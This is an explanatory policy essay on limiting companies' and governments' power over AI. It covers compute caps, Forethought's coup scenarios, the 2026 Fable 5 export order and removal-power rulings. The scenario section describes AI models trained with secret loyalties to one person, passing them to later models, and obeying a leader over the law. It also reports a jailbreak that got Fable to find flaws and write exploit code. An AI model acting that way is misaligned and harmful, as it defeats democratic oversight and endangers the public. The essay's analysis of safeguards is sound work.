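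To spare small companies, California's 2025 law applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This would also spare a well-funded laboratory these duties if it kept its best models for its own use.

If no company has yet reached a cap on training runs, the cap stops the leaders first and lets others catch up. If one company has already trained a model above the cap and may keep using it, the cap protects that company's lead. The government could avoid this by making the company stop using the model or share it, though sharing may be unacceptable if the model is dangerous. Caps on a company's total compute are less likely to protect the leader, since they restrict the largest holders directly.

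Rules that require government permission pose a greater risk to competition than reporting duties do. Under Belfield's plan, a developer without approval could not accumulate enough chips to compete, so established companies would have a strong reason to influence the approvals. He also explores merging the leading projects into a single partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. This might be safer than a race, but the partnership would have no competitor in the member countries.

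Sastry and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, list concentration of power among the risks of controlling compute. They recommend exempting small-scale computing, reviewing the controls regularly and giving companies procedural protections. Those safeguards would help small developers but would not reduce how much compute the largest companies hold. A law meant to do that would need a separate limit on how much compute one company could own or use.

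## Scenarios and incidents in which limits give governments too much power

The main objection to every direct limit on companies' control over AI is that it gives power to the officials who enforce it. An official who can stop a laboratory from buying chips, releasing a model or moving its weights could use the same power to punish a company that has angered the president, or to reserve the best models for the government. An income tax gives officials less of this power, because they collect money but don't decide which models run. The evidence for the objection is a set of scenarios about AI more capable than today's and a few incidents from 2026.

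### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that coups are hard because even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, leak plans or strike. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers mostly stay loyal to democratic institutions. The paper then assumes that AI surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and that robots can replace soldiers. A leader with such AI might need hardly anyone's cooperation.

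Much then depends on who controls the AI, and each path to a coup requires control of something different. A head of state could insist that AI systems in the army and civil service obey him over the law. The head of a laboratory could train a model to be secretly loyal to her and have it pass that loyalty on to every later model it helped build. Or a few people could keep the strongest models to themselves, perhaps because the models were too dangerous to release.

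| Path to power | What the group has to control | Forethought's main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering military AI to stage a coup | The command of robots and drones | Divide command among several officials, with a possible court veto |
| Planting secret loyalties | The training of models that the military later uses | Audit the models and buy from several suppliers |
| Hacking military AI | A hacking model far better than anyone else's | Use the model to secure critical systems first, under joint supervision |
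| Building weapons in secret | Weapons-design AI and automated factories | Make several government bodies oversee the work |
| Removing checks on a leader gradually | AI for political strategy, surveillance and enforcement | Ban partisan use and share strategic AI widely |

In one of Forethought's scenarios, the United States government takes control of AI from companies in 2030 by merging the leading projects into one for national security. The project's director replaces its researchers with AI that obeys only him, and orders it to make all later models secretly loyal to him. No outside organisation has good enough AI to detect this. The armed forces put the models into drones and tanks, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director has combat robots surround the White House.

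In another scenario, the government acts too late. A company automates its research, raises trillions of dollars and builds factories full of robots. When officials try to break it up, its chief executive orders the robots to make an army of small drones. Limits on companies can therefore help prevent a coup by a company, even though they can also make one by the government possible.

In both scenarios, access to models and compute matters more than shareholder votes, because an official who can use a company's strongest model without supervision does not need a say in who runs the company.

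Forethought wants laboratories to train models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties. Independent auditors would inspect the weights, the training data and the code. The laboratory would record a digital fingerprint of the weights and check it regularly to detect later tampering. Laboratories would share information about new abilities with legislators from all major parties. Governments would avoid merging AI development into one project unless other risks made that necessary. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but expects some would-be rulers to act only if they came across an easy opportunity.

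One of its warnings applies to taxes as well as direct limits. Governments that depend on oil revenue often become less accountable to their citizens, and a government that depended on revenue from AI companies might too.

A scenario can show how a danger could arise and which safeguard might interrupt it, but not how likely the danger is. The 2030 scenario requires at least five things to happen: the merger, the replacement of the researchers, an undetected loyalty, wide military use and commanders' failure to regain control. If each had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have about a 3% chance. At 90% each, it would have about a 59% chance. The scenario provides no basis for choosing between these figures. It also describes only one path to the danger, so a low figure would not show that the overall risk was small.

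### The order that took Fable offline

The most important real incident took place in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few organisations that would use it to defend software.

Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either version. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. It could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both versions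 off for everyone.

The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, defended the order. He said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated.

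On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both versions. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government early access to future models, and staff and compute for joint research. In his letter ending the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and gave the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

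### A doubtful legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation usually required for new rules. Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Officials had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

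Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several problems with the order. The department cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from particular countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the order to nearly all foreigners. It also cited a law on emerging technologies. Even if that law covers Fable, giving someone access to the model may not be an export. Handing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as one, but Fable users receive only the model's answers, not its weights.

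The department could reply that access gives away some of the technology, because foreign laboratories can use the answers to train their own models. But under its rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the version a computer runs, is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter became public, thought export law could plausibly support some kind of order. He also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to cover remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if existing law clearly covered it.

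A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted the order a week later after negotiating with Anthropic, not because of a court ruling.

### What the incident says about state power

The order shows that the US government can force a leading model offline within hours without owning shares in the company or passing a new law. Whether officials abused this power is less clear. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that earlier in the year, the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order against Fable. The government reportedly did not plan to impose similar export controls on models with comparable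 hacking abilities. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to.

Officials also seem to have been worried about more than Anthropic. They had a specific report from Amazon, one of the company's investors, and they lifted the controls after 18 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that they also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. That request makes a personal vendetta a less complete explanation, but it also shows that officials could restrict a second company's model without issuing an order.

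For several days, more than 100 American companies and federal agencies could use Mythos while the public had neither version. This was a mild form of the exclusive access that Forethought warns about. Its report recommends sharing dangerous abilities with the legislature as well as the executive, but Anthropic's new commitments mostly give access to executive agencies.

The dispute with the Defense Department also tests Forethought's suggestion that laboratories use contracts to restrict what governments do with AI. Forethought argues that a government can't change a contract's terms on its own. Anthropic held to its terms, but the government could punish it for doing so. A contract may therefore protect the public only if the company can afford to lose the government as a customer.

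### Sacks's warning and the case for a statute

A week before the Fable order, Sacks warned against the government owning AI companies, in response to Senator Sanders's plan for a public fund that would hold half of each large company's shares. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. He feared that a central government AI could spy on Americans, rewrite history and make public benefits depend on approved behaviour. He expected conservatives to be among its targets.

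Sacks's warning is a prediction, and he supported it mainly with comparisons to China's social credit system and to social media's limits on speech during the pandemic. Ownership could make such abuse easier, since the fund's representatives would sit on every board and could press for changes. But his support for the Fable order is hard to reconcile with a fear of ownership alone. The government decided who could use Fable without owning shares, and it could try to influence what models tell people in the same way.

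His objection also applies to the voluntary stakes that President Trump and OpenAI discussed. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that these deals would be more dangerous than a public fund created by law. Companies could give the president shares in return for weaker regulation, and the public might never learn what he had promised. This administration or the next could then cancel the deal without consulting anyone. The professors cite the Fable order as evidence that companies, too, would be safer under a statute than under informal relations with officials.

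That argument works only if the statute replaces the informal powers. If Congress created a fund but left export law as it is, the Commerce Department could still send another letter. Anthropic has called for a law that would let the government block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process. Such a law would have to specify whether officials could still use export controls for the same purpose.

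### Whether a president could dismiss the commissioners

Under Sanders's bill, a commission would vote the public's shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz say the commission is modeled on the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to protect the commission from political pressure. Two Supreme Court decisions of 29 June 2026 make that protection doubtful.

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason, overruling a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect them. The Court held that an agency uses executive power when it makes rules for private parties, judges cases or sues in federal court, and that the president must be able to control those who use this power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that members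 of dozens of similar agencies probably now serve at the president's pleasure.

In *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted 5 to 4 to make an exception for the Federal Reserve. The president can dismiss its governors only for cause, after notice and a hearing, and courts can review his decision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority relied on the history of the First Bank of the United States. The federal government owned part of that bank, but its directors answered only to private stockholders.

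Judges would probably treat an AI commission more like the Federal Trade Commission than the Federal Reserve. The commission could argue that it resembles the First Bank because it would own and vote shares in companies instead of making rules. But the First Bank was independent because private investors chose its directors. The president would appoint the AI commissioners, who would use their votes to promote aims such as public safety and worker welfare. The Court also tied its exception for the Federal Reserve to a tradition of keeping monetary policy out of politics, and AI has no such tradition.

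If so, the size of the public stake matters much more. A president who controlled a 5% stake without votes would gain little power over a laboratory, but one who could dismiss the commissioners might control half the votes in every large AI company at once. A statute would still be more transparent than a private deal, but it could produce far more of the fusion that Sacks fears.

Congress could make the commission harder to capture without limiting dismissals. The Congressional Research Service lists several options, including Senate approval of new members, a minimum number of members present for any decision, and a requirement that decisions win more than a simple majority. Suppose five of the seven commissioners had to agree before the fund could vote its shares. If a president dismissed three who opposed him, the remaining four could not vote the shares as he wished until the Senate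 approved a replacement.

A deadlocked commission would keep power from the president but could return it to the founder. In the earlier example, the fund has 300 of a company's 600 votes and the founder has 200. If the deadlock stops the fund from voting and the company's rules let the meeting go ahead without it, she has 200 of the other 300 votes and can choose the directors.

### Ways to divide the state's control

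Requiring several bodies to approve an order is the most direct way to divide control. Governments already do this, for example when the Senate has to confirm a president's nominee. Forethought would extend it to large groups of military robots. If three bodies each have a 20% chance of approving an abusive order and decide independently, there is less than a 1% chance that all three will approve it. If one president can dismiss the heads of all three, the chance could be close to 20% or higher. After *Slaughter*, Congress would do better to include a court or a committee of legislators than to add another agency. Requiring more approvals also makes it slower to stop a model that really is dangerous.

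Court review has worked in some cases, but it takes time. President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, on 25 August 2025, and 15 days later a judge ordered that she stay in office. At that speed, a court would have restored Fable only three days before the government did. Congress could let officials suspend a model immediately but require the suspension to end after two weeks unless a judge extended it. Federal courts already use a similar rule for temporary restraining orders that a judge issues without hearing the other side.

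Publishing votes is easier to arrange. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns shares in thousands of companies, announces its votes five days before each shareholder meeting. Sanders's commission would publish its votes only once a quarter, which might be too late for anyone to object. Neither rule would expose pressure outside the meeting, such as Lutnick's call to the head of U.S. Steel. The public saw the Fable letter only because Bloomberg obtained it and published it four days after it arrived.

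An expiry date limits a power only if someone other than the holder of that power has to renew it. The First Bank of the United States had a 20-year charter, and Congress let it lapse in 1811. By contrast, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it, and presidents have extended the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year since. Extending a fund's voting rights or a veto over model releases past its expiry date should therefore require a new vote in Congress.

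The government could also build its own compute and let others run it. The Energy Department owns supercomputers at national laboratories, but universities and companies run most of those laboratories under contract, and outside scientists help decide which projects get computing time. This arrangement has worked for research, but the machines are too small to offset the power of the largest AI companies. Frontier, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, has about 38,000 AI chips, each slower than an H100, whereas Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025. A public cluster large enough to compete with Google would give researchers and smaller companies an alternative, but if it replaced the private laboratories, it would become the single project in Forethought's 2030 scenario.
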